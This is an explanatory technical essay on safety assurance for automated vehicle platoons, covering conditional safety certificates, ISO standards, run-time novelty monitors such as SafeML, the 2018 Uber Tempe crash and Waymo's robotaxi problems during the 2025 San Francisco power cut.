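*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that gradually lengthens the gap between vehicles as the radio link gets worse. The test vehicles need a time gap of 1.2 seconds without information from vehicles further ahead, and aim for 0.8 seconds with it. At 20 metres per second, these gaps are 24 and 16 metres, plus a small fixed distance.

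When the radio delay grows, the controller first changes how much weight it gives to the speeds of the two vehicles ahead. For the last vehicle in their test platoon, this is enough as long as

0.8 + *h* ≥ 1.2 + delay

where *h* is the vehicle's own time gap in seconds and 0.8 is that of the vehicle in front. With *h* = 0.8, the condition holds for delays of up to 0.4 seconds. At the largest delay in the design, 0.6 seconds, *h* has to rise to 1.0 second, which adds 4 metres at 20 metres per second. The car then informs the vehicles behind it so that they can adjust as well.

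The researchers tested this in a simulation with four vehicles and on one-tenth-scale model vehicles. The gaps did not change after the first increase in delay. After the second, the last vehicle dropped back, then closed up again when the radio recovered. The method guarantees collision avoidance only once the gaps have settled, and the transition has not yet been analysed. The transition matters because a car that suddenly loses contact is already too close to rely on its own sensors. It needs at least four seconds to open the gap from 16 to 24 metres while driving 2 metres per second slower than the vehicle ahead.

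*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) covers the more urgent case of a ten-vehicle platoon whose leader brakes suddenly while messages are being lost. The method bounds the difference between the simulated and true minimum distances, so in that test a simulated minimum of less than one metre does not prove that the vehicles avoid a collision.

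### The cost of too much caution

A platoon wastes fuel if its cars fall back too readily. If a car lengthens its gap after every lost message, the platoon keeps stretching and closing up. Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues therefore want the controller to react only to lasting changes in the delay, but leave the rule for recognising such changes to later work.

Needless braking is worse in a platoon than in a single car, because it happens more often and every vehicle behind the one that brakes has to react. Suppose a car checks ten images a second and falsely detects an obstacle once in 100,000 images. If the false detections are independent and the car brakes for each one, it will brake needlessly about once every 2.8 hours. In a platoon of ten such cars, one of them will brake needlessly about every 17 minutes.

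The right threshold depends on what the car does when it reaches it. Let *p* be the probability of an obstacle, *M* the harm of ignoring a real one and *F* the harm of reacting to a false one. Reacting is better if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a postponed join, the joining car should stay in its lane when the probability of an object in the gap exceeds about 0.1 per cent. For hard braking inside a platoon, the threshold should be higher because a false alarm can cause a crash. If a missed obstacle is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9 per cent. A single threshold for both actions would make the car either join when the risk of a collision is too high or brake too often.

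Thresholds can also end a car's reaction too soon. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) warns that a sudden drop in the estimated probability of an object could end a braking manoeuvre early. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting a second, lower threshold for releasing the brakes, or by requiring several images in a row without a detection before release, but both measures make false alarms last longer.

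Schneider and colleagues report that uncertainty wrappers often give such high values that a car would take countermeasures too often. Combining several images helps, and so does ignoring uncertainty that doesn't affect the driving. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes the second approach. It creates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each, and estimates how much the car would gain from knowing which version is true. If the gain is large enough and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle, the system queries a larger model over the network. For example, a query about whether a disputed gap is free is useful if the car plans to change lanes, because the answer affects its path, but not if the car is staying in its lane.

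Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated route of about 110 metres with seven vehicles and four unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones and a bin. A car that treated every unfamiliar object as an obstacle took 25.94 seconds. With their system, the car took 22.35 seconds, about 14 per cent less, and queried the larger model twice. A car that queried the model at fixed intervals took 24.09 seconds and made four queries.

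The method can account for only the uncertainty that the car's own perception system estimates. In a separate test on real street scenes, the estimated uncertainty of an object's position was only moderately correlated with the actual error (about 0.4). In simulated images, the car's detector flagged only 61 per cent of objects of unfamiliar types.

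## How can safety be shown when future partners are unknown?

The safe distance in a platoon depends on figures that other vehicles supply, such as the leader's speed. A manufacturer selling a car that relies on such figures needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A conventional safety case describes a finished system in known surroundings, but a platoon exists only once vehicles meet on the road, and some of them may be released years after the others.

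There are too many combinations of vehicles to test them all. Suppose 20 manufacturers each have five software versions in use. The resulting 100 kinds of vehicle can line up in a platoon of three in 100³ = 1 million ways, and in a platoon of eight in 10¹⁶ ways. Assessing each kind once takes only 100 assessments, but for each one the assessors must state what they assume about the other vehicles. Rushby argued early on, in *Runtime Certification* (2008), that certification needs an overhaul because many systems take their final form only when someone installs or runs them.

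### Safety cases that fit together

The CrESt book edited by Böhm and colleagues describes a two-stage process. During design, engineers write a *modular safety case* for each machine on its own, stating what the machine can guarantee and what it needs from its surroundings and partners for those guarantees to hold. When machines form a group, a person or a computer connects their safety cases and checks whether the combined argument holds. The group then keeps monitoring whether these needs are met, and reduces or ends the collaboration if they are not.

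In the book's adaptable factory, people remain part of this check. After the machines are rearranged, software lists the possible hazards, such as a robot arm injuring a worker who is loading parts. The software rates this risk at the highest level of a machine safety standard and looks for a protective function of equal reliability, which the robot's safety cover provides. A safety engineer then approves the new arrangement, in keeping with European machinery law.

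The engineers also prepare a map that links expected uncertainties to hazards, and hazards to a small set of responses, such as a slower operating mode. Many uncertainties can share one response, which keeps the software simple. Böhm and colleagues acknowledge that the map may be incomplete because the published lists of uncertainties it relies on may have gaps.

A platoon on a motorway cannot stop while an engineer reads the results, as a factory can, so its vehicles have to do the second stage without human help.

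### Contracts for a platoon

For platoons, Böhm and colleagues recommend writing a specification of the group itself before anyone builds a vehicle for it. The specification defines the roles, the minimum requirements for each role and the hazards of the whole group. Engineers analysing one car would find that weak braking can cause a collision, but in a platoon it can cause a pile-up. Manufacturers must follow the specification if they want their vehicles to take part.

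Its requirements take the form of contracts. Some of these matter only during development, for example those that fix how a follower reacts to a failed sensor. Others contain guarantees that vehicles exchange while driving, and these can fail in two ways:

- In a *contract discrepancy*, no available guarantee satisfies a vehicle's demand. The vehicle ends the collaboration with that partner, and the platoon splits.
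- In a *contract violation*, a vehicle can prove from its own data that a partner is breaking a guarantee. It switches to a more cautious mode for a certain time and notifies the partner.

Suppose the leader guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high, and it reports 72 km/h. The follower is also driving at 72 km/h, but its radar shows the gap shrinking at 4 km/h, so the leader's true speed is about 68 km/h. If the follower's own measurements can be wrong by at most 1 km/h in total, they prove that the leader's report violates the guarantee.

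### What a conditional certificate contains

The guarantees that vehicles exchange come from *conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts, a method from the Fraunhofer institute IESE. According to *Overture*, the institute's guide for practitioners, a certificate lists the guarantees a system may be able to give, the demands it makes on partners, and *run-time evidence*, meaning facts the system checks itself, such as whether a sensor is working. AND and OR gates connect these parts, so software can calculate which guarantees hold at any moment.

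When systems meet, they first check whether their certificates are compatible. A guarantee meets a demand only if both concern the same type of service and the guaranteed value satisfies the demanded one. The direction of this comparison depends on the quantity. A guaranteed speed error must be no larger than the demanded limit, so a guarantee of at most 2 km/h satisfies a demand for at most 4 km/h. A guaranteed sensor range must cover the demanded range, so a guarantee of 0 to 50 metres satisfies a demand for 0 to 30 metres. If an engineer entered the wrong direction for speed errors, the software would accept an error of 4 km/h where the follower can tolerate only 2 km/h.

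The check also depends on a shared vocabulary, because it cannot detect that two manufacturers define a gap differently.

Mutual dependence causes another difficulty. The procedure in Fraunhofer IESE's guide adds systems to a graph one at a time and rejects any system with a demand that no system already in the graph can meet. When a car joins a platoon, the follower needs the leader's speed, and the leader needs the follower's notice that the gap is open. If each vehicle had a single certificate, neither could enter the graph first, so engineers would have to divide the certificates by service.

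Once the systems are working together, each one repeatedly collects its evidence and sends the others an update on which guarantees it can still give. The software takes a majority vote over recent samples to avoid reacting to a single false reading. With three samples, it responds to a failed sensor only after the second bad sample.

### When a guarantee weakens during the drive

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents certificates for a platoon of two trucks. A human drives the leader, and software controls the follower's speed. The follower uses the RSS formula to calculate how far behind the leader to stay. If the leader reports too high a speed, the follower overestimates the leader's braking distance and drives too close.

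The leader can measure its speed with its wheel sensors and also calculate it from the engine speed. While both methods work, the leader guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high. If the wheel sensors fail, it can still guarantee that the reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high. The follower accepts either guarantee, provided that messages take less than 300 milliseconds and that it can determine its own speed reliably.

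The formula gives the extra distance in metres. The distances in the table are for the cars from the earlier braking example instead of trucks, with a friction of 1.1 for the leader. The reaction time is 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, to allow 0.3 seconds for the message delay.

| State of the platoon | Leader's guarantee | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Reported speed at most 2 km/h too high | 26.7 m |
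| Leader's wheel sensors fail | Reported speed at most 4 km/h too high | 27.7 m |
| Both of the leader's speed sources fail | None | No safe platooning |
| Messages take 300 ms or longer | Can arrive too late to use | No safe platooning |

Losing the wheel sensors adds only a metre to the distance, so the intermediate level is well worth having. Without it, the same fault would end the platoon. The allowance for message delay adds much more, about 8 metres, even when nothing has failed.

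The change between levels is less safe than it appears in the table. When the wheel sensors fail, the vehicles are 26.7 metres apart but need to be 27.7 metres apart. The gap stays too short while the leader notices and reports the fault, and then for another second if the follower drives 1 metre per second slower than the leader. The follower could avoid this by always keeping 27.7 metres, but then it would gain nothing from the better guarantee.

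### Guarantees for learned components

Each condition in these certificates is either true or false. This works for a speed error with a firm limit, but engineers can describe a learned component only by how often it is wrong. Reich and colleagues leave probabilities for uncertain perception to future work.

A certificate could still contain a statistical guarantee. For example, a vehicle's certificate might guarantee that in daylight, with less than 3 millimetres of rain per hour, its detector misses at most 0.2 per cent of the vehicles in a gap, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The error limit would come from tests, as in an uncertainty wrapper, and the vehicle would check the light and rain as run-time evidence. A retrained detector would need new tests, so a software update could invalidate the guarantee.

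Combining such guarantees takes more care than just connecting them with AND and OR gates. For example, two cars might each have a guaranteed error rate of at most 0.2 per cent.

- If the joining car needs both reports to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 per cent, however the errors are related.
- If it needs only one of them to be right, multiplying the rates gives 0.0004 per cent. This assumes independent errors, which the guarantees do not cover, so on their own they support only 0.2 per cent, which is 500 times as high.

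An OR gate that treats two learned detectors as full backups for each other would therefore claim far more safety than the evidence supports.

### What the standards cover

Suppose another vehicle reports that a gap is free although a motorcycle is in it. The standard that applies depends on why the report is wrong:

- The sender's camera or computer is broken. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including the interaction of several systems. According to the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, it does not cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken.
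- The camera works as designed but cannot detect a motorcycle in the dark. This belongs to ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise without a fault.
- A learned component misreads a clear image. ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers such weaknesses and describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use in a safety argument.
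- An attacker sent the report. ISO 21448 excludes this case, which falls under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

The receiving car gets the same message in all four cases and usually cannot tell which standard's failure it is dealing with.

All three safety standards are under revision, and they differ in how far they cover information from outside the vehicle:

| Standard | Status in early December 2026 | Information from outside the vehicle |
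|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current; draft of a new Part 8 in a 12-week ballot since 14 October | Covered where a malfunction or the interaction of vehicle systems causes the hazard |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition current; work on a draft second edition since 3 July | Scope names remote users and back offices, but not other vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 edition current; due for revision since 10 February | Scope names object detection outside the vehicle, but excludes the development of such systems |

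ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering shared perception. A car manufacturer that follows it has to consider the risk that a roadside camera misses a pedestrian and the car relies on the result. But the document does not govern how the camera's maker trains and tests its detector. ISO suggests using it as a reference where no guidance exists for roadside equipment.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but leaves the technical solution to the manufacturer. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets minimum detection ranges for a car's own sensors. The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves most requirements for vehicles to the existing approval rules, although lawmakers must take its requirements for high-risk AI into account when they extend those rules. None of these documents defines a guarantee that one manufacturer's car could send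 to another's.

### Who is responsible for a wrong message?

Because the standards leave this open, two manufacturers can each assume that the other has dealt with an error. *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021), from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, notes that safety engineers can solve the problems of multi-vehicle functions in different ways, and suggests extending the existing specifications. 5GAA's later report, *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions, Phase 2* (2025), develops a concept of "mutual trust" with technical, organisational and certification aspects.

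One approach, proposed in *S2V2X*, is to treat received messages as another sensor with its own safety requirements. This puts most of the burden on the receiver. It fits normal development practice, because a manufacturer is already responsible for the sensors it chooses. But although the manufacturer can test a radar before buying it, it can't choose which cars will send messages to its own.

Reich and colleagues divide responsibility between the vehicles instead. The follower has overall responsibility for the distance, because only it can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio link fails. The leader is responsible for the guaranteed accuracy of the speed it reports. If it guarantees accuracy to within 2 km/h and reports a speed that is 5 km/h too high, the error lies with the leader. If it announces that it can guarantee only 4 km/h and the follower still calculates with 2 km/h,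 the error lies with the follower. This determines which engineers must prevent each failure, but not who pays after a crash.

### Is run-time certification necessary, and is it enough?

Supporters of run-time checks argue that open groups leave no alternative. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* says that completing a safety case during development is virtually impossible for such groups, because their structure forms only in operation. Böhm and colleagues, however, accept that engineers could assure a platoon completely in advance if an industry standard fixed its vehicles and services in enough detail. Run-time checks are therefore necessary only when manufacturers want more freedom than such a standard allows, for instance to admit vehicles with better or worse sensors. Even then, the vehicles need a standard for their certificates.

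The main objection is that a run-time check compares statements instead of testing the systems they describe. If the leader's certificate is wrong, a match between its guarantee and the follower's demand does not show that following is safe. An independent assessor may have examined the evidence before the truck went on sale, but the follower cannot repeat that examination on the road. The run-time evidence that the wheel sensors are working properly also comes from the leader's own diagnosis.

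Vehicles can check some of the claims they receive from others, and Antonopoulos and colleagues describe several tests for shared perception. An object that a car reports should lie within that car's field of view. If a car reports being somewhere a second car can see, the second car should detect it there. Where two cars' views overlap, the cars should agree on which places are occupied. These tests can expose gross errors, but not in places that only the sender can see.

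Statistical guarantees are harder to check than firm limits. Suppose a partner guarantees an error rate of 0.1 per cent in its reports, but the true rate is 1 per cent. If errors are independent, the chance that 100 checked reports contain no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A partner that does meet the 0.1 per cent rate still has an almost 10 per cent chance of making at least one error in 100 reports. Neither a single error nor a clean record over a short drive is therefore good evidence of whether a partner is keeping its guarantee. For learned components, the assurance has to come largely from testing before the drive.

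A car can avoid much of this problem if it uses outside information only to become more cautious. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* reports that even unreliable hazard warnings improved safety and comfort without weakening the car's baseline guarantees. This result supports accepting a warning about a motorcycle from a partner of unproven reliability, at least where a false alarm does little harm. A report that the gap is free needs much stronger evidence. A platoon cannot rely on warnings alone, because its short following distances depend on trusting the vehicle ahead.

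### Demonstrations so far

The demonstrations are small. Böhm and colleagues simulated three vehicles that were already driving as a platoon on a straight, flat motorway without tunnels. They tested one safety contract by feeding false values into a distance sensor. Without error detection, the fault disturbed the distances between the vehicles. The simulation included neither certificates from competing manufacturers nor a vehicle joining the platoon.

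The two-truck example by Reich and colleagues shows how engineers can derive certificates from a safety analysis, but it includes no driving results. Fraunhofer IESE's guide uses the example of a robot that picks parts from boxes while a person brings and removes them. The institute also ran the certificate software on a 64 MHz processor, comparable in speed and memory to chips in safety-critical products. However, according to the guide, engineers cannot yet verify the compiler that turns the certificate code into a program.

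Larger tests would also need common methods. Antonopoulos and colleagues point out that test facilities combining real and simulated vehicles are not yet standardised, which makes results from different facilities hard to compare. A convincing trial would put vehicles from several manufacturers on a test track without joint preparation, weaken their guarantees during the drive, and include at least one vehicle whose certificate is wrong.

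## What can a system do in a situation nobody foresaw?

Certificates and design models cover only the situations that engineers have described. If a car's software treats road friction as uncertain, it can respond to every possible value by assuming the worst one and lengthening the gap to the vehicle ahead. But if the designers never considered loose cargo, nothing in the software represents it, so the software can't assume a worst value and may have no response when a mattress slides off a lorry in the middle of the platoon.

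ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car joins a platoon on a dry day | The camera misses a dark motorcycle at night |
| Unknown | An odd-looking trailer that the software happens to treat correctly | Loose cargo that the software ignores |

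Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the system may drive. They search for unknown ones with test drives and simulations, but some always remain. If test cars cover a million kilometres without meeting a new hazard, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometres a year would encounter unknown hazards about 4,500 times a year.

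### Limits on measured conditions

The simplest way to notice unfamiliar conditions is to compare measurements such as rainfall, speed and position with the limits of the target application scope. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, did part of this in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the automated driving software would start only on roads that Uber had mapped. Uber also ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow, but relied on the person in the driver's seat to follow that rule.

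Such checks cover only the conditions on the list. One of these cars was within every limit on the night it killed a pedestrian. The road was dry, and the car was on a mapped route and below its maximum speed of 45 mph (72 km/h).

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Other methods examine the sensor data or the learned component. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) groups them by the evidence they use. Some train a second network on the perception network's past successes and failures, or record how well a detector worked at the same place before. Others look for contradictions, such as an object that appears in the left camera's image but not in the right one's, or that vanishes for a few images and then returns. A third group uses the model's uncertainty estimate, which is often too low for unfamiliar data.

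A good detector also has to ignore harmless changes. In one of Manchingal's tests, a network's uncertainty stayed low when a handwritten 3 was tilted by up to 30 degrees and rose at larger tilts.

False alarms are a serious problem because unfamiliar objects are rare. In the simulated images of Chen and colleagues, the car's detector flagged 61 per cent of objects of unfamiliar types. If one image in 10,000 contained such an object and the detector also flagged 1 per cent of ordinary images, it would raise 61 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million images. Only about one alarm in 165 would be genuine.

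### Comparing recent data with training data

SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced in 2020, examines a batch of recent inputs instead of a single input. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes how it works. During design, engineers store the distribution of the training data and choose a threshold. During operation, the software calculates how far the recent inputs are from that distribution. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the system can reject the model's output or start a fallback.

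One suitable measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each value *x*, the software calculates the share of training values and the share of recent values that are at most *x*. The distance is the largest difference between these two shares across all values of *x*.

For example, ten training images might have brightness values of 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Five recent images might have values of 20, 30, 35, 45 and 60.

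| *x* | Share of training images up to *x* | Share of recent images up to *x* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 45 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.7** |
| 60 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The distance is 0.7, so the recent images are much darker. If every recent image were darker than every training image, the distance would be 1 whether the recent images were slightly darker or almost black. The Wasserstein distance, another option in SafeML, also accounts for how far apart the values are.

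The threshold depends on the batch size. With a very large training set and 50 independent images from the same conditions, chance alone pushes the distance above 1.36/√50 ≈ 0.19 about 5 per cent of the time. A car that takes ten images a second completes 720 such batches an hour, so it would raise about 36 false alarms in that time. To reduce this to one false alarm every ten hours, engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 0.31. Consecutive images from a car are also very similar, so the threshold would have to be higher still.

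The distance computed from a batch of images changes when the surroundings change, as in fog or a foreign city, but a single strange object hardly affects it. If the mattress appears in one image out of 50, it can change the distance by at most 0.02. Filling the batch also takes five seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres.

### Novelties that the testers chose

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) turns the distance into a score. The researchers added artificial disturbances such as blur and fog to traffic-sign images, then fitted a curve relating the distance to the model's error rate. They applied the same curve to images of house numbers and repeated the procedure for a person detector.

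| Familiar images | Score | Unfamiliar images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0–0.11 | House numbers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.01–0.15 | City street scenes | 0.43–0.47 |

Each range comes from ten batches. A threshold of 0.5 would flag all the house numbers and none of the street scenes. A threshold of 0.3 would separate all 40 batches correctly, but it was chosen with the results already known. Even with no false alarms in 20 familiar batches, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

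The demonstration does not compare the scores with the detector's errors on the street scenes, so it is unclear whether 0.45 was too high or too low. House numbers are also an easy test because the whole image changes. When a police officer stops traffic, the correct behaviour can change completely while the image still looks like an ordinary street. A detector that passes the house-number test may therefore miss this kind of novelty, and engineers can only test it on novelties they have thought of.

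### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving at about 71 km/h when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, away from any crossing. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. NTSB investigators reconstructed what the software did next:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
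|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
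| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did register uncertainty, since it labelled unknown objects "other". But it was designed to treat those objects as stationary and to ignore them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed. Those positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software labelled her. The CrESt researchers advise that recognition software should be able to output "unknown", but this helps only if the rest of the system responds cautiously to that output.

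The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but took no action for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to react, but she received no warning during the delay and was looking down while her phone streamed a television show. By the end of the delay, even the strongest braking that the design allowed could not prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

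Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. If it had braked at once, within the design's limits on deceleration and how quickly it could increase, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 56 km/h. Braking at 1.8 m/s² from the first detection would have stopped the car in time. Even after the label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, 4 to 5 m/s² would have been enough, which was within the design's limit of 7 m/s².

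Uber knew about this scenario, but its software never gave pedestrians away from a crossing the goal of crossing the road. The company's test drivers told investigators that they regularly met people crossing outside crossings, and their training included motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber made several changes afterwards:

- The software keeps an object's past positions when its label changes.
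- It considers that a pedestrian may cross anywhere.
- It brakes immediately in an emergency, even if it can only reduce the impact. Braking may also build up four times as fast, which by the same calculation would have lowered the impact speed to about 36 km/h.
- The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, stays on. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.
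- Two people sit in each test car, and a camera monitors whether the driver is watching the road.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this result is weak evidence for faster roads.

### What a doubtful system can do

A monitor is only useful if an alarm leads to a safer action. Rahman and colleagues list handing control to a simpler but safer system, handing it to a person, and switching to a fail-safe mode. For a car, there are several options of increasing severity:

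- *Slow down.* At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 19 metres from 15. Slowing down also gives the sensors time to collect more data.
- *Widen margins.* The car keeps further away from everything it detects, including objects it cannot identify. This does nothing about objects it has not detected.
- *Leave the group.* The car no longer depends on its partners' messages, but it needs their cooperation to get out safely.
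- *Ask for help.* A person or a larger computer examines the scene. If the answer takes ten seconds, a car at 20 metres per second has travelled 200 metres, so it usually has to slow down or stop first.
- *Stop in a safe place.* Engineers call the manoeuvre that leads there a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

Arizona's rules for driverless cars give a complete stop as an example of a "reasonably safe state", but a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to change lanes using the perception system that is now in doubt. Slowing down early is often the best first step because it leaves all the other options open.

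### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule for dark traffic lights, which the company describes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles stop and take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. This person advises the car and does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

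The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. At a city hearing in 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager said the cars coped well at first, but that their requests for confirmation overloaded the remote staff as the evening went on. Waymo has about 70 of these staff. Some cars blocked traffic while they waited at junctions for an answer.

Suppose 100 cars share five assistants, each of whom answers one request a minute. If each car asks once an hour, fewer than two requests arrive per minute, and there is rarely a queue. In a power cut, each car might ask after every ten minutes of driving. The assistants can still help only five cars a minute, so at any time about 50 cars are driving, five are getting help and 45 are stopped in the queue, where each waits about nine minutes. Staffing for a normal day is based on cars becoming uncertain at different times,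 but a power cut makes them all uncertain at once, for the same reason.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on, which leaves up to 64 stops that may have needed someone to move the car. Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for each car on its own, but it was hazardous when it held up emergency vehicles. One stationary robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

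Some of the cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. His view is fair in that the cars had recognised the dark traffic lights and mostly handled them correctly. But the rule for when to ask for help was part of the design, and Waymo had introduced it when its fleet was much smaller. Some requests may also have been unnecessary. Waymo notes in its filing to the state regulator that nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received at every stop.

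According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now inform its whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars don't need to request a human check at each dark light. This replaces thousands of requests with one message, but it also removes the check at junctions where drivers, pedestrians and police are all improvising, so the cars' own perception has to be good enough without it. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews.

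### When one vehicle in a platoon retreats

If the fourth of eight vehicles in a platoon stops in its lane, the four behind it have to stop too, with only a short gap in which to do so. The fourth vehicle should therefore announce that it is about to stop and brake gently if the danger allows.

Several vehicles may also retreat together, because the same fog can set off the alarm in all of them. Suppose all seven followers have to lengthen their gaps from 16 to 24 metres, and each does so by driving 2 metres per second slower than the vehicle ahead. If they all start at once, the last vehicle has to drive 14 metres per second slower than the leader. In a platoon travelling at 20 metres per second, it would slow to 6, which is dangerous for any traffic behind it. If the leader instructs them to open the gaps one after another, no vehicle has to slow by more than 2 metres per second, but this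 takes 28 seconds instead of 4.

Neither option is good in thick fog. The leader can help by first slowing the whole platoon, since shorter braking distances make the existing gaps safer. This requires a working radio link, and a car that cannot rely on the other cars' messages has to open its own gap without waiting for its turn.

### Once the situation is known

After an incident, engineers can move a scenario from the unknown row of the ISO table to the known one. Making the scenario safe is harder, as several of Waymo's problems in 2026 show.

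*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The company updated the software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the recall.

Waymo's problems with motorway roadworks followed a similar course. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past signs closing a motorway ramp. In November, three Waymo cars entered another active construction closure near San Francisco. California found that such incidents kept recurring despite corrective measures, and barred the cars from its motorways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that there was no collision and nobody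 was hurt. Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed motorway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Closed lanes are an ordinary situation, and Waymo knew about them before the November incidents. But roadworks vary in their cones, signs, lighting and layout, so a correction that works for the recorded cases may not work for the next one. In a platoon, a leader that enters a closed lane could take every follower in with it.

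Waymo also restricted motorway driving outside California while it evaluated its cars' performance. Narrowing the target application scope in this way is the most reliable response to a known but unsolved hazard, because it does not depend on the car recognising the hazard.
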